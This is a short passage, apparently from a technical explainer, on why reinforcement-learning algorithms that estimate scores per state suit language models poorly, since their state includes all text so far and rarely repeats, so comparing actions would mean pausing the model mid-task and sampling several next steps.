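The algorithms estimate scores separately for each state, which is practical only when there are few states. A language model's state includes all the text so far, so the model will rarely reach the same state twice by chance. To compare actions in the same state, a developer would have to stop the model partway through a task and sample several next steps from that point.
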